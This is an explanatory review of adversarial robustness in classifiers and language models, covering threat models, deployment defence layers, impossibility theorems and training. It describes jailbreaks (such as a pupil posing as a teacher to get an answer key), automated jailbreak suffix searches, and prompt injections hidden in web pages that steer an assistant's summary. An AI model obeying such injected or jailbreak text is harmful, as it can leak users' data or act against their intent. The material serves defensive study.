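# The limits of making language models resistant to crafted inputs, and what follows for deployment

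## What "fully resistant" means, and the background needed

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning system's ability to keep giving acceptable outputs when someone designs inputs to make it fail. Research on it began with programs that sort emails and photographs, and now covers the language models behind chatbots, coding assistants and agents (programs in which a model's output triggers actions such as sending a message or running code). Attackers have had the advantage for most of that time. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea et al., 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a field in which researchers kept proposing defences that stronger attacks then broke. It also cites theoretical results implying that fully robust systems "may be mathematically impossible without additional assumptions". People use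 "fully robust" to mean several different things, and what those results rule out depends on the meaning.

### Classifiers and language models

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. For example, it might take a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, represented as about 150,000 numbers, and return the label "panda". A training algorithm adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, called weights, until the classifier gives the right label for most examples in a labelled training set, so nobody has to write the rules by hand. Many of the filters that companies place around chatbots are also classifiers, with labels such as "harmful" and "harmless".

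A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. In the standard description, given in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the model maps a sequence of tokens x₁, …, xₙ to a probability for every possible next token, written p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ). The surrounding program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. A three-token reply whose tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 therefore has probability 0.36.

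An attack on a language model changes the probabilities of its possible outputs, so the same input can fail once and work on the next try. A chat service joins the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's message and any retrieved documents into one sequence of tokens, which the model receives as its input.

### Adversarial inputs, jailbreaks and prompt injections

An adversarial input is an input built to make a model give an output its operator does not want. It can look harmless. *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (2025) reports that adding the remark that cats sleep most of their lives to a maths problem more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer. Rewording can also be enough. Liang, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, shows a simple maths problem that a model answers correctly, then incorrectly after the problem is reworded without changing its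 meaning. Newer models have the same weakness. For *Seirênes* (2026), researchers trained a small model to write misleading hints and appended one to each problem in seven hard benchmarks. They found that the hints lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, two much stronger models that were not involved in the training. A typical hint starts with a valid step and then adds an unjustified one.

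A jailbreak is a user input that gets a model to do something its developer or operator has trained or configured it to refuse. Suppose a school sets up a tutoring assistant to give hints but never final answers. A pupil writes that she is the teacher and is checking the answer key, and the assistant gives her the answers. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak research, defines this formally. The attacker starts with a request P that the model would refuse and applies a transformation T. The attack succeeds if a judge decides that the model's response to T(P) fulfils P. The judge compares the response with P because T may have changed the wording beyond recognition. A universal jailbreak is one reusable method that works on most forbidden requests in a domain.

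In a prompt injection, the model reads text in a web page, email or other material and obeys it as if the user or operator had written it. For example, a cooking site might include white text on a white background telling any AI reader to praise pineapple, and an assistant asked to summarize the page then praises pineapple in its summary. Microsoft found 31 companies whose "Summarize with AI" buttons hid instructions for the visitor's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Vassilev and colleagues also use "direct prompt injection" for some attacks by the user, but the narrower sense above is more useful for design because the user is then usually the victim.

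Whether a system resists attack depends on the attacker. A threat model specifies what attackers know, what they may change, what resources they have and what they want. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute how each change to the input will affect the output. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read replies. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a test of seven language models, uses a typical black-box threat model. The attacker may write any text and try again after each reply, but cannot see the system prompt. The defender may add filters and rewrite the system prompt, but may not retrain the model. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker succeeds, or the share of scenarios in which the attacker succeeds within a set number of attempts. The test counts partly harmful answers as successes,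 which raises this rate.

Image research mostly limits the attacker to small changes to a given picture, while jailbreak research usually lets the attacker send any text. The threat model should therefore specify how many attempts the attacker gets, since a model may withstand ten attempts and fail within ten thousand. It should also specify what the attacker knows about the defence. Vassilev and colleagues want new defences to be tested against adaptive attacks, which are designed by people who know how the defence works.

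### How the problem came to light

Research on attacks against machine learning predates chatbots. Vassilev and colleagues trace it to work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to studies from 2004 of spam filters, which senders could evade by altering their messages. The subject drew wide attention in 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues took photographs that a neural network classified correctly and used an optimisation procedure to find small changes that would raise its error. The altered photographs looked the same to a person, but the network labelled them differently. In the example used in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), a network no longer labels a photograph of a panda "panda". Biggio and colleagues independently found a similar method, also in 2013.

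*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) discusses two reasons these errors matter. An image altered to cause errors in one network often caused errors in others with different designs or training data, so an attacker could prepare it on one model and use it against another. Much simpler classifiers had the same fault, which was evidence against the idea that it was unique to deep networks.

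Text was harder to attack automatically than images, because an attacker can change a pixel by an invisible amount, but a search over text has to jump from one word-piece to another. In 2023, Zou and colleagues overcame this for chat models with an automated search for a string of tokens that, when added to a forbidden request, made the model likely to comply. They ran the search on small open models and found that the strings also worked on commercial models the search had no access to. The strings succeeded in up to 84% of cases on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but in only 2.1% on Claude.

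Those figures come from models that are now several generations old, and developers have since made fixed tricks much less effective. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test of three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed. Fixed disguises of a request rarely worked, and most of the successful attacks were ones that revised themselves after each refusal. Over the two attack families that the testers ran against all three models, the success rate was 2.72% for Fable 5, 5.76% for Opus 4.8 and 8.19% for Fable 5.1, the newest of the three. Resistance has improved a great deal since 2023, but a newer version can still be less resistant than an older one.

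### The layers of a deployed system

A company that deploys a language model seldom relies on the model alone. The usual layers are these.

| Layer | What it does | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Adjusts the model's weights so that it declines certain requests | Probabilistic |
| System prompt | Tells the model in words what to do and what to avoid | Probabilistic |
| Input filter | Inspects the prompt before the model receives it and blocks some prompts | Probabilistic, if learned |
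| Output filter | Inspects the reply before it reaches the user or another program | Probabilistic, if learned |
| Monitor | Looks for signs of attack across conversations or actions and raises an alarm | Probabilistic, if learned |
| Ordinary code | Enforces permissions, blocked destinations and required confirmations | Deterministic |

The last column uses a distinction from Microsoft's (2025) account of its own defences. A probabilistic defence lowers the chance that an attack works but may miss some instances. A deterministic defence guarantees that a particular attack will not succeed, even though the system contains a language model. Microsoft classes system prompts and its attack-detecting classifier as probabilistic, and access permissions as deterministic.

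A layer counts as probabilistic when its behaviour is learned and statistical, even if nothing in it is random. Microsoft explains the first group by randomness, such as the random draw of tokens, but that is only part of the reason. An operator can turn off the random draw, so that the model always picks the likeliest token and the same prompt always gives the same reply. The model is then deterministic, but it still fails on some inputs because it learned its behaviour from examples instead of following written rules.

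Deterministic controls guarantee only the rule as written. A list of banned words stops those words every time but does nothing about a paraphrase. The useful rules govern actions. When an outside researcher showed that an injected instruction could leak a user's data through the web address of an image, Microsoft blocked that route in code, so the injection might still influence the model but the data could not leave that way. With a confirmation button, code can ensure that no email leaves until the user presses "send", but it can't ensure that the user reads the email first.

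### Existence, cost and harm

Arguments about whether models are "breakable" often conflate three claims: that a bad input exists, that an attacker can find it without spending more resources than the attack is worth, and that finding it leads to harm. Each can be true without the next, and each requires different evidence.

The weakest claim is that a bad input exists. It is also the easiest to establish, since one example proves it and a theorem can prove it without any example. But such a proof gives little indication of how hard the input is to find. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10¹⁰⁰ strings of twenty tokens, and someone who can only guess may never find a bad one. Zou and colleagues tested several search methods on one model, Vicuna, trying to make it produce 100 specified harmful strings. Their own method succeeded on 88 and an older one on 25, while two others succeeded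 on none. The model and the inputs that would have worked were the same in every test, so the difference came from the search method.

That example also shows why a failed attack is weak evidence of safety. A tester using either of the two unsuccessful methods could have reported a success rate of zero. Vassilev and colleagues warn that current evaluations may underestimate what attackers with more time, resources or luck can find, and that results can become outdated as new attacks appear. A measured rate is best treated as specific to the attackers tested and the effort they put in.

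Attacks can also take much less effort than the research literature suggests. Vassilev and colleagues recount a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake sites that collect passwords. The investigators identified 100 adversarial samples among 4,600 that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had made them by cropping, masking or blurring images, without using optimisation.

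The harm a crafted input can do depends on the system around the model. Microsoft notes that many prompt injections have no security impact, and it counts one as a vulnerability only when it has such an impact, such as a data leak or an action the user did not intend. The pineapple line above is a successful attack that takes a minute to write, but it only produces a silly summary. If the same assistant could read the visitor's mailbox and send messages, a line no harder to write could make it forward private emails to a stranger, even though the model itself would be no weaker. With jailbreaks, the harm more often depends on what the answer adds to what the user could already find out or do. A tutoring assistant that reveals its answer key and a model that gives real help with a weapon have failed in the same formal sense, but the second failure can do far more harm.

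### Resistance and usefulness

A model that answers every prompt with the same refusal is perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. Its attack success rate is zero, even against an attacker with unlimited money and full access to the weights. But the model is also useless, so a claim of resistance is uninformative unless it comes with an account of what the model can still do.

The same trap exists for classifiers, where it depends on how "adversarial example" is defined. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) gives three definitions in use. Write f(x) for the label the classifier gives to an input x, c(x) for the true label, and x′ for a slightly altered version of x. An adversarial example may be an x′ whose label differs from the one the classifier gave x, f(x′) ≠ f(x); one whose label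 is wrong for the altered input, f(x′) ≠ c(x′); or one whose label is wrong for the original, f(x′) ≠ c(x). For an accurate classifier and tiny changes, the three definitions nearly coincide. But a classifier that labels everything "panda" has no adversarial examples under the first definition, because its label never changes, while under the other two it fails on every picture of anything else.

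Serious claims about resistance therefore specify how useful the model remains, since increasing one tends to reduce the other. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* noted in 2014 that no model had yet resisted adversarial changes while keeping the best accuracy on ordinary images. Vassilev and colleagues still describe the trade-off between robustness and accuracy as inherent. They recommend plotting the two together to find the designs where neither can improve without worsening the other. For a chat model, the counterpart of accuracy includes the share of legitimate requests it answers properly. A filter that stops nearly every attack but also turns away a third of a pharmacist's questions about overdoses has given up usefulness for resistance, possibly more than necessary.

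A system is fully resistant, under a stated threat model, if no input available to the attacker can make it produce a forbidden output and it still handles ordinary requests to a stated standard. The requirement to handle ordinary requests makes this hard. Microsoft calls injection through outside text an inherent risk of current language models. Several theorems show that, under certain assumptions about the data, even a perfectly accurate classifier must have adversarial examples close to most of its inputs, though Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues doubt that real photographs meet those assumptions.

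## Why high-dimensional inputs leave a mistake nearby

These theorems rest on a property of many high-dimensional spaces called concentration of measure, which means that almost every point lies close to any set that takes up a sizeable fraction of the space. If a classifier's mistakes form such a set, almost every input has a mistake close by, however the classifier is designed. The mathematics is sound, but it is unclear whether photographs and sentences are distributed in the way the theorems require.

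### Why almost everything is close to a large set

The northern hemisphere covers half the surface of a globe. Adding a strip 0.1 radians wide (5.7 degrees of latitude) south of the equator raises the share to 55%. A sphere of radius 1 in 1,000 dimensions consists of all lists of 1,000 numbers whose squares add up to 1. Adding the same strip to half of this sphere raises the share to more than 99.5%, because a point's height above the equator is only one of its 1,000 numbers. The average square is 1/1,000, so a typical height is about 0.03, and nearly every point lies within 0.1 of the equator.

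The region where a classifier errs may be ragged or scattered, unlike a hemisphere. But by the isoperimetric inequality, a hemisphere gains the least from a margin of fixed width of all sets that cover half the sphere, so the figure is at least 99.5% for any half, however irregular. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) use a general form of the bound in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* In n dimensions, a margin of width ε leaves out at most √(π/8) · exp(−(n−1)ε²/2) of the sphere, a bound that shrinks exponentially as n grows.

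A useful classifier is wrong on far less than half of its inputs, so the argument needs a second step. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) provides it for any space with this property. Suppose mistakes make up 1% of the space, and any half of the space, together with a margin of width b around it, covers more than 99%. Then the points within b of a mistake must make up more than half of the space. Otherwise, the points farther than b from every mistake would make up at least half, and a margin of width b around them would reach some of the mistakes, which is a contradiction. Since the points within b of a mistake make up more than half of the space, widening the margin by another b covers more than 99% of it.

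Making a model more accurate moves its mistakes only slightly farther from a typical input. For a given error rate, mistakes are hardest to reach when they form a single round cap, which *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) identifies as the shape that grows least when all points within a given distance are added to it. On the 1,000-dimensional sphere, the average point is about 0.07 from a cap holding 1% of the points and about 0.16 from a cap holding one point in ten million. Two random points are typically 1.41 apart. Cutting the error rate by a factor of 100,000 therefore only about doubles the distance to the nearest mistake.

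Gilmer, Metz and colleagues observed this in trained networks in *Adversarial Spheres* (2018). They generated points on two spheres of different sizes with the same centre, and trained networks to tell which sphere a point came from. Even networks that misclassified fewer than one in ten million random test points made mistakes close to typical points, and an attacker could find these mistakes by searching only points on the spheres.

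That task can also be solved perfectly. The radii were 1.0 and 1.3, so a rule that checks whether a point is more than 1.15 from the centre makes no mistakes and withstands any change shorter than 0.15. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) gives another robust method for such data, based on the distances between points, and notes that training standard networks to be robust on it is extremely hard when the dimension is large. The geometry therefore implies that a model with a small but nonzero error rate has errors nearby, but it does not rule out an error rate of zero.

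### The theorem for images

An image made of n numbers between 0 and 1 is a point in the n-dimensional unit cube. Shafahi and colleagues prove a theorem for this cube that applies even to a classifier that makes no mistakes on ordinary images. It has four assumptions:

- Each class of images, such as "panda", has a probability density over the cube, and for the class in question this density never exceeds a finite number U.
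- The classifier gives exactly one label to every point of the cube, including points that look like nothing at all, and each label's region has a well-defined volume.
- The classifier gives the label in question to at most half of the cube's volume. With two or more labels, at least one always meets this condition.
- The size of a change is its straight-line length ε, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the n numbers. (The theorem also has versions for other measures of distance.)

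Draw an image at random from the class. Then, with probability at least

1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε),

either the classifier already mislabels the image or some change of length at most ε gives it a different label. The published statement has 2π instead of π in the exponent, a misprint that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues corrected from the proof.

The large set in this proof is the region where the label differs from the class's own. It fills at least half the cube, so a margin around it leaves little room for safe points. For ε = 1, the safe points fill a volume of at most exp(−π)/(2π), or about 0.0069. If a class has density at most U, at most a fraction 0.0069 × U of its images lie there. With U = 1, at least 99.3% of the images are either mislabelled or within distance 1 of another label. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, n is 3,072 and the cube's diagonal is about 55, so a change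 of length 1 is small. Spread evenly over the pixel values, it shifts each by less than 5 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

However, U = 1 describes pure static, in which every possible image is equally likely. A class like that fills the whole cube, so any second class would overlap with it. If ten classes divided the cube evenly, each would have U = 10, and the guarantee at distance 1 would fall to 93%. Once U passes about 145, the formula gives a negative number, so there is no guarantee.

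Real classes easily exceed a U of 145. If every image in a class is dim, with all its numbers between 0 and 0.5, the class fits into a fraction 1/2³⁰⁷² of the cube, so U is at least 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵. For such a class, the formula stays below zero until ε reaches about 26. A change of that length is not small, because it shifts a typical number by 0.47, almost the whole range from the darkest to the brightest value in the class.

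Shafahi and colleagues used handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, which are 28 by 28 pixels, to show that the density matters more than the number of dimensions. They enlarged each digit by replacing every pixel with a b by b block of identical pixels. This multiplies the number of dimensions by b², but they proved that the best possible robustness, relative to the size of the image, stays the same. A classifier for either size can handle the other if the digits are first shrunk by averaging each block or enlarged by copying pixels. In the formula, U grows just enough to cancel the effect of the extra dimensions.

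They then compared enlarged digits (3,136 numbers each) with CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs (3,072 numbers each). Both have ten classes. The photographs were far easier to attack, with or without adversarial training (training on attacks labelled with the right answers). On this account, the photographs are more vulnerable because there is more variety within each class. Photographs of a truck vary much more than drawings of a seven, so they spread over more of the cube and have a lower U.

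*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) replaces the cube with the assumption that a smooth generative model produced the data. Such a model turns a list of random numbers into an image, and small changes to the list make small changes to the image. The random lists have the concentration property, and because the model is smooth, the images have it too. This limits the robustness of every possible classifier. Some small changes to an image also fool several accurate classifiers at once. How well the result applies to photographs depends on how closely a smooth model can imitate them.

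### From images to strings of text

For text, a natural distance is the number of positions at which two strings have different tokens. Mahloujifar and colleagues use a bound for strings of n tokens in which each token is drawn independently of the others. If a set of strings has probability p, then the strings within b replacements of that set have probability at least

1 − exp(−b²/n) / p.

Suppose a filter errs on 1% of strings of 1,000 tokens. For 99% of all strings, the bound gives b = √(1,000 × ln 10,000), or about 96, so replacing at most 96 tokens is enough to reach a string that the filter gets wrong. If the filter erred on only one string in a million, 136 replacements would be enough. This number grows only with the square root of the length, so at 100,000 tokens and a 1% error rate it is about 960, less than 1% of the text.

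Real text badly violates the independence assumption. The assumption allows each position to have its own distribution, but the token in one position must carry no information about the token in any other. Text generated this way would read like a random series of words. Language models work only because earlier tokens help predict later ones.

Strong dependence between tokens can remove concentration. Suppose a filter receives only two documents, equally often, a 1,000-token English contract and a Finnish translation that differs from it at every position. If the filter errs only on the Finnish version, its error rate is one half, yet getting from the English version to an error requires replacing all 1,000 tokens. Concentration can survive other kinds of dependence. Mahloujifar and colleagues include random orderings of a fixed set of items among the spaces that concentrate, even though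 each position in an ordering depends on the others. The theorem therefore does not establish whether real text concentrates.

Replacing tokens may also change the meaning. In the theorem, a mistake is a wrong label for the *new* string. Replacing 96 tokens could turn a request for a poison recipe into a request for a soup recipe. If the filter blocks the soup request, that counts as a mistake, but it doesn't help the attacker, who needs a string that still makes the forbidden request and gets past the filter. The theorem does not guarantee that such a string is nearby.

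For many jailbreaks, it hardly matters whether a mistake is near a normal input, because the attacker can send any text and exploit a mistake anywhere. Distance matters more for a prompt injection inside a document that has to look normal to human readers. The geometric theorems are therefore weaker evidence about chatbots than their titles suggest.

### Why natural data may leave room for a robust classifier

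People can still recognise objects in photographs after small changes to the pixels. In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) take this as a sign that the impossibility theorems are too general to describe natural images. They work out what properties data must have for a robust classifier to exist.

Suppose a classifier errs on at most a share δ of inputs, even when an attacker may make any change of length up to ε. Pal and colleagues prove that at least one class must then have at least 1 − δ of its probability inside a set whose volume is at most C · exp(−nε), where C is the volume of the region that the classifier gives that class's label. The safe inputs are those that lie deeper than ε inside their region, and in high dimensions almost none of a region's volume is that deep. For example, peeling a shell of thickness 0.1 from a ball of radius 1 in 3,072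 dimensions leaves less than one part in 10¹³³ of its volume. A robust classifier is possible only if the data fit into such tiny spaces. (Pal and colleagues call such data "concentrated", which is easy to confuse with concentration of measure. "Packed" is clearer.)

The classes must also lie apart from each other, since two classes might be packed into the same place. If each class has nearly all its probability in its own set, and very little within 2ε of the other classes' sets, then a robust classifier exists. It essentially gives each class's label to everything within ε of that class's set. Pal and colleagues construct an example on the same sphere that Shafahi and colleagues studied. One class is concentrated around a pole and the other is spread evenly over the rest. A classifier with a flat boundary between them resists small changes to the input. The impossibility bound rules nothing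 out here, because the first class's density has no upper limit.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues then measured how tightly real images are packed, using photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and AI-generated pictures, which the classifier had to match to one of ten image generators. They drew a box around each class, aligned with the main directions in which its images vary. For the seed photographs at 32 by 32 pixels, a typical class fitted into about one part in 10¹⁰⁶⁷ of the cube's volume, and the fraction was far smaller at higher resolutions. The estimates are rough, because they expanded a few hundred to a few thousand originals per class to at least 30,000 images by flipping, cropping and similar edits, but the volumes would have to be wrong by more than a thousand orders of magnitude to bring U below 145. At the sizes of change that fool real networks, the theorem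 for the cube therefore gives no guarantee for these images.

This does not show that a robust classifier for them exists, because the classes must also be far enough apart. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider that generally intractable to check for real images. Even where Pal and colleagues' conditions hold, their proof gives no general method for finding the classifier.

### How much observed fragility the geometry explains

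Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, searched real image collections for a region that held at least as many images as an existing network got wrong, but gained as few as possible when expanded by the largest change the attacker is allowed. If such a region exists, concentration alone cannot force a classifier with that error rate to fail under attack on a larger share of images than the expanded region holds.

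| Images and allowed change | Adversarially trained network: ordinary error | Same network: error under attack | Region found: share of images | Same region with the margin added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, up to 0.3 per pixel | 1.20% | 10.70% | 1.35% | 8.28% |
| CIFAR-10, up to 8/255 per number | 12.70% | 52.96% | 14.22% | 29.21% |

The network for digits was close to the limit that the search found, but the one for photographs failed under attack almost twice as often as concentration requires. The real limit could be lower, because the search considered only regions built from boxes. The same team concluded that concentration "is not the sole reason" for the fragility of existing classifiers. They also pointed out that finding a region of mistakes does not produce a classifier that errs only there, and that training one might be infeasible. The networks in the table date from 2018,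 so the gap applies to the best training methods of that time.

More input dimensions make trained networks easier to attack. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank the same pictures to four sizes and trained 192 networks on them, using four designs and four training or defence methods. They then measured the average squared change per input value that was enough to fool a network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. As image width grew from 64 to 400 pixels, this figure for the most robust network at each size fell by a factor of about 6 for food pictures and more than 20 for AI-generated ones.

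The average change per number can mislead here, because the larger images contain 39 times as many numbers. The total length of the change rose by a factor of roughly 1.3 to 2.7, but the cube's diagonal grew by a factor of about 6, so the change became smaller relative to the diagonal. If the extra pixels had only been copies, as in the enlarged digits, the best achievable average would have stayed the same. The drop in the average must therefore come from the finer detail in the larger images, from the networks, or from both, and the experiment does not separate these causes.

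Attackers often want one particular wrong answer, which takes only a moderately larger change to the input than causing any error. In the same experiments, forcing a chosen label took about two to four times the average squared change needed for any wrong label. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also proved that, as the dimension grows, the extra change becomes negligible relative to the change an untargeted attack needs. They again assume that the classes have bounded density, which is not true of their own images.

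Another line of research drops the assumptions about data and applies the geometry to the network's weights. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, studies a fixed input to a convolutional network, a common design for images that applies the same weights at every position of the input. The weights are random, as they are before training. With high probability over the choice of weights, some change of roughly 1/√d of the input's length as a vector flips the sign of the output, where d is the number of values the input has at each position.

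The constants in this result are large. In the version that states them, which covers only some types of network, an input with 10,002 numbers in a single position has about a 98% chance that some change of at most 12% of its length flips the output. A colour photograph read pixel by pixel has only three numbers at each position, so the result guarantees nothing for it. Daniely's proof also gives no way to find the change. For random networks without the convolutional structure, earlier work that Daniely summarises showed that a single step of gradient descent, the basic method for adjusting inputs or weights, finds one. Training changes the weights, so neither result carries over directly to a trained model.

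The geometry makes nearby mistakes unavoidable for data spread widely through their space, such as random static, points scattered evenly on a sphere, or independently drawn tokens, provided the classifier makes some mistakes or has to divide the whole space between its labels. Photographs are packed so tightly that the published bounds give no useful limit for them, and natural text violates the assumption behind the bound for strings. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep-learning theory, concludes that the sphere argument probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself. A robust classifier for natural images may well exist, in which case much of the observed fragility comes from how training selects among the classifiers that fit the data.

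## Why training does not find the robust model

People can recognise objects in photographs despite both tiny and plainly visible changes. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) laid semi-transparent geometric patterns over photographs from ten classes and asked six people to name the object. On average, the people were right more than 93% of the time even under the heaviest pattern, while networks not trained on such patterns often did much worse even under the lightest. Even if a model as robust as people exists, ordinary training can miss it for several reasons, all of which can apply at once.

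### Many tiny changes add up

A linear classifier multiplies each input value xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds up the results and chooses a label according to whether the total is positive. If an attacker may change every value by at most ε, the most damaging change moves each value by exactly ε, up or down depending on the sign of its weight. The total then shifts by

ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation of adversarial inputs on this sum. It grows with the number of input values, n, even though no value changes by more than ε.

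Suppose a panda detector has 1,000 inputs between 0 and 1, each with a weight of +1 or −1. It measures each input from the midpoint of the scale, adds up the weighted values, and reports a panda if the total is positive. In pictures of pandas, inputs with weight +1 average 0.005 above the midpoint and inputs with weight −1 average 0.005 below it. In other pictures the pattern is reversed. The total therefore averages +5 for pandas and −5 for everything else. If the inputs vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, the total has a standard deviation of about 1.6, so the detector is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who moves every input by 0.01 in the worst direction, only a fifth of its standard deviation, shifts the total by 10. The average panda then scores −5, and the detector gets 99.9% of pandas wrong. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting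 the total by about 0.3.

Real data behave similarly. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits, but 99% after they shifted each pixel by 0.25 in the direction that increased its error. People could still read the shifted digits. Deep networks are not linear as a whole, but their designers prefer components that behave almost linearly because these are easier to train. The same one-step attack therefore works on them. The attack computes whether raising each input value would raise or lower the network's error, then shifts every value by ε in the direction that raises it.

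Unlike a linear classifier, a deep network can hold its output constant around each training image and change it only in the space between classes, so a large enough network can represent a robust function. Ordinary training does not require this, because it rewards only correct labels on the training images themselves. The linear explanation accounts for how small changes add up, but it does not establish that real photographs contain many weak signals worth learning.

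### Fragile patterns that really predict the label

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave evidence that they do. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average. A useful feature is robust if that average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every input, and fragile otherwise. Each input of the panda detector is a useful but fragile feature because it shifts by 0.005 with the class and by 0.01 under attack.

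To test whether photographs contain such features, they built a training set that looked mislabelled. They took each photograph, say of a dog, and picked a new label at random, say "cat". Then they altered the photograph slightly, so that an ordinary network classified it as a cat while a person still saw a dog, and stored it with the new label. They trained a new network from scratch on the altered photographs, and it did well when tested on unaltered photographs with their proper labels. The dogs' ears and snouts could not have helped it, because the new labels had nothing to do with them. The network must have learned from the slight alterations, and what it learned also applied to photographs of real cats.

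In a harder version, a fixed rule determined the new label from the old one, so a network relying on visible shapes would learn the wrong answers. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated both versions, and both networks again did far better than chance on ordinary photographs. Fragile features also explain why an attack prepared on one network often works on another, since networks trained separately on similar data tend to learn the same features.

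Ilyas and colleagues also rebuilt the training images to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained network used, and found that ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust model. This suggested that the data was more at fault than the training method. This result has held up less well. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment with attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 8/255, the model trained on rebuilt images classified only 2.0% of attacked images correctly, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained model. They found that the rebuilt images still contained fragile features.

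Some attacks use no real feature of the data. Crawford and colleagues detected them by training four more copies of a network from different random starting points and checking whether an attack on the original also changed the copies' answers. If it did not, the attack had exploited a blind spot specific to the original network. Random cropping, flipping and similar edits restored the correct label for about 86% of these images, compared with under 5% for ordinary attacks. Blind-spot attacks made up a sizeable share of successful attacks when the allowed change to the image was very small, while attacks on fragile features dominated when it was larger. Removing every fragile feature would therefore still leave some adversarial inputs, as Ilyas and colleagues had acknowledged was possible.

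### What robustness costs in data, parameters and computation

Even a training method that aims at robustness may not have enough data to reach it. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Schmidt and colleagues studied two classes shaped like round, overlapping clouds in d dimensions. With a suitable amount of noise, a single labelled example is enough to learn an accurate classifier. But if an attacker may change every coordinate slightly, any learning method needs a number of examples that grows roughly with the square root of d. The theorem assumes that each class follows a bell curve in every direction, which is not true of photographs.

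Experiments nevertheless support its main claim. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) adversarially trained the same network on different mixtures of real and computer-generated CIFAR-10 images. The network classified 57% of attacked images correctly when trained only on the real training set, and 74% when nine in ten training images came from a pool of 50 million generated ones. Accuracy on ordinary images also rose, from 77% to 94%.

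Bubeck and Sellke's *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021) relates a model's robustness to its number of parameters, or weights. Suppose a model with p parameters fits n examples of d numbers each so closely that it has memorised some of the noise in their labels. Then, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, its output must somewhere change by at least √(nd/p) per unit of change in the input. About n parameters are enough to memorise the examples, but doing so smoothly takes about n × d. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with 3,072 numbers each, n × d is about 154 million. The theorem assumes noisy labels, weights of limited size and inputs with the concentration property, which raw photographs may well lack. It also has little bearing on a model that sees each image once and memorises nothing.

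Computation can be an obstacle even when data are plentiful. *Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) constructs a task that a simple linear rule solves accurately but not robustly. A robust classifier exists, and a moderate number of examples contains enough information to identify it, but no efficient algorithm that learns only from averages estimated over the data can find it. Many common techniques are of this type. The task was designed to be hard, so the result does not show that a task such as recognising animals is hard in the same way. The paper also proves that, for many kinds of task, if a robust classifier exists, an algorithm with unlimited time can find one from relatively few examples.

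Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 image models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, against visible changes such as patterns, altered colours and artistic renderings. On average, attacks succeeded about 3 percentage points less often on models with ten times as much training data, and about 13 points less often on models ten times as large. The larger models also tended to have more data, so the two effects are hard to separate. Data selection also mattered. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, was trained on a curated collection, and models trained on roughly 155 times as much data came close to its robustness but did not match it.

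### Training against attacks

Adversarial training changes the goal itself. If θ stands for the weights, L for the error on one example and S for the set of allowed changes, it seeks

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ],

where E is the average over images x with labels y. The inner maximum represents the attacker, who looks for the change δ that causes the largest error. The outer minimum is the trainer, who adjusts the weights to make even that error small. A fragile feature no longer lowers the error, because the attacker can turn it against the model.

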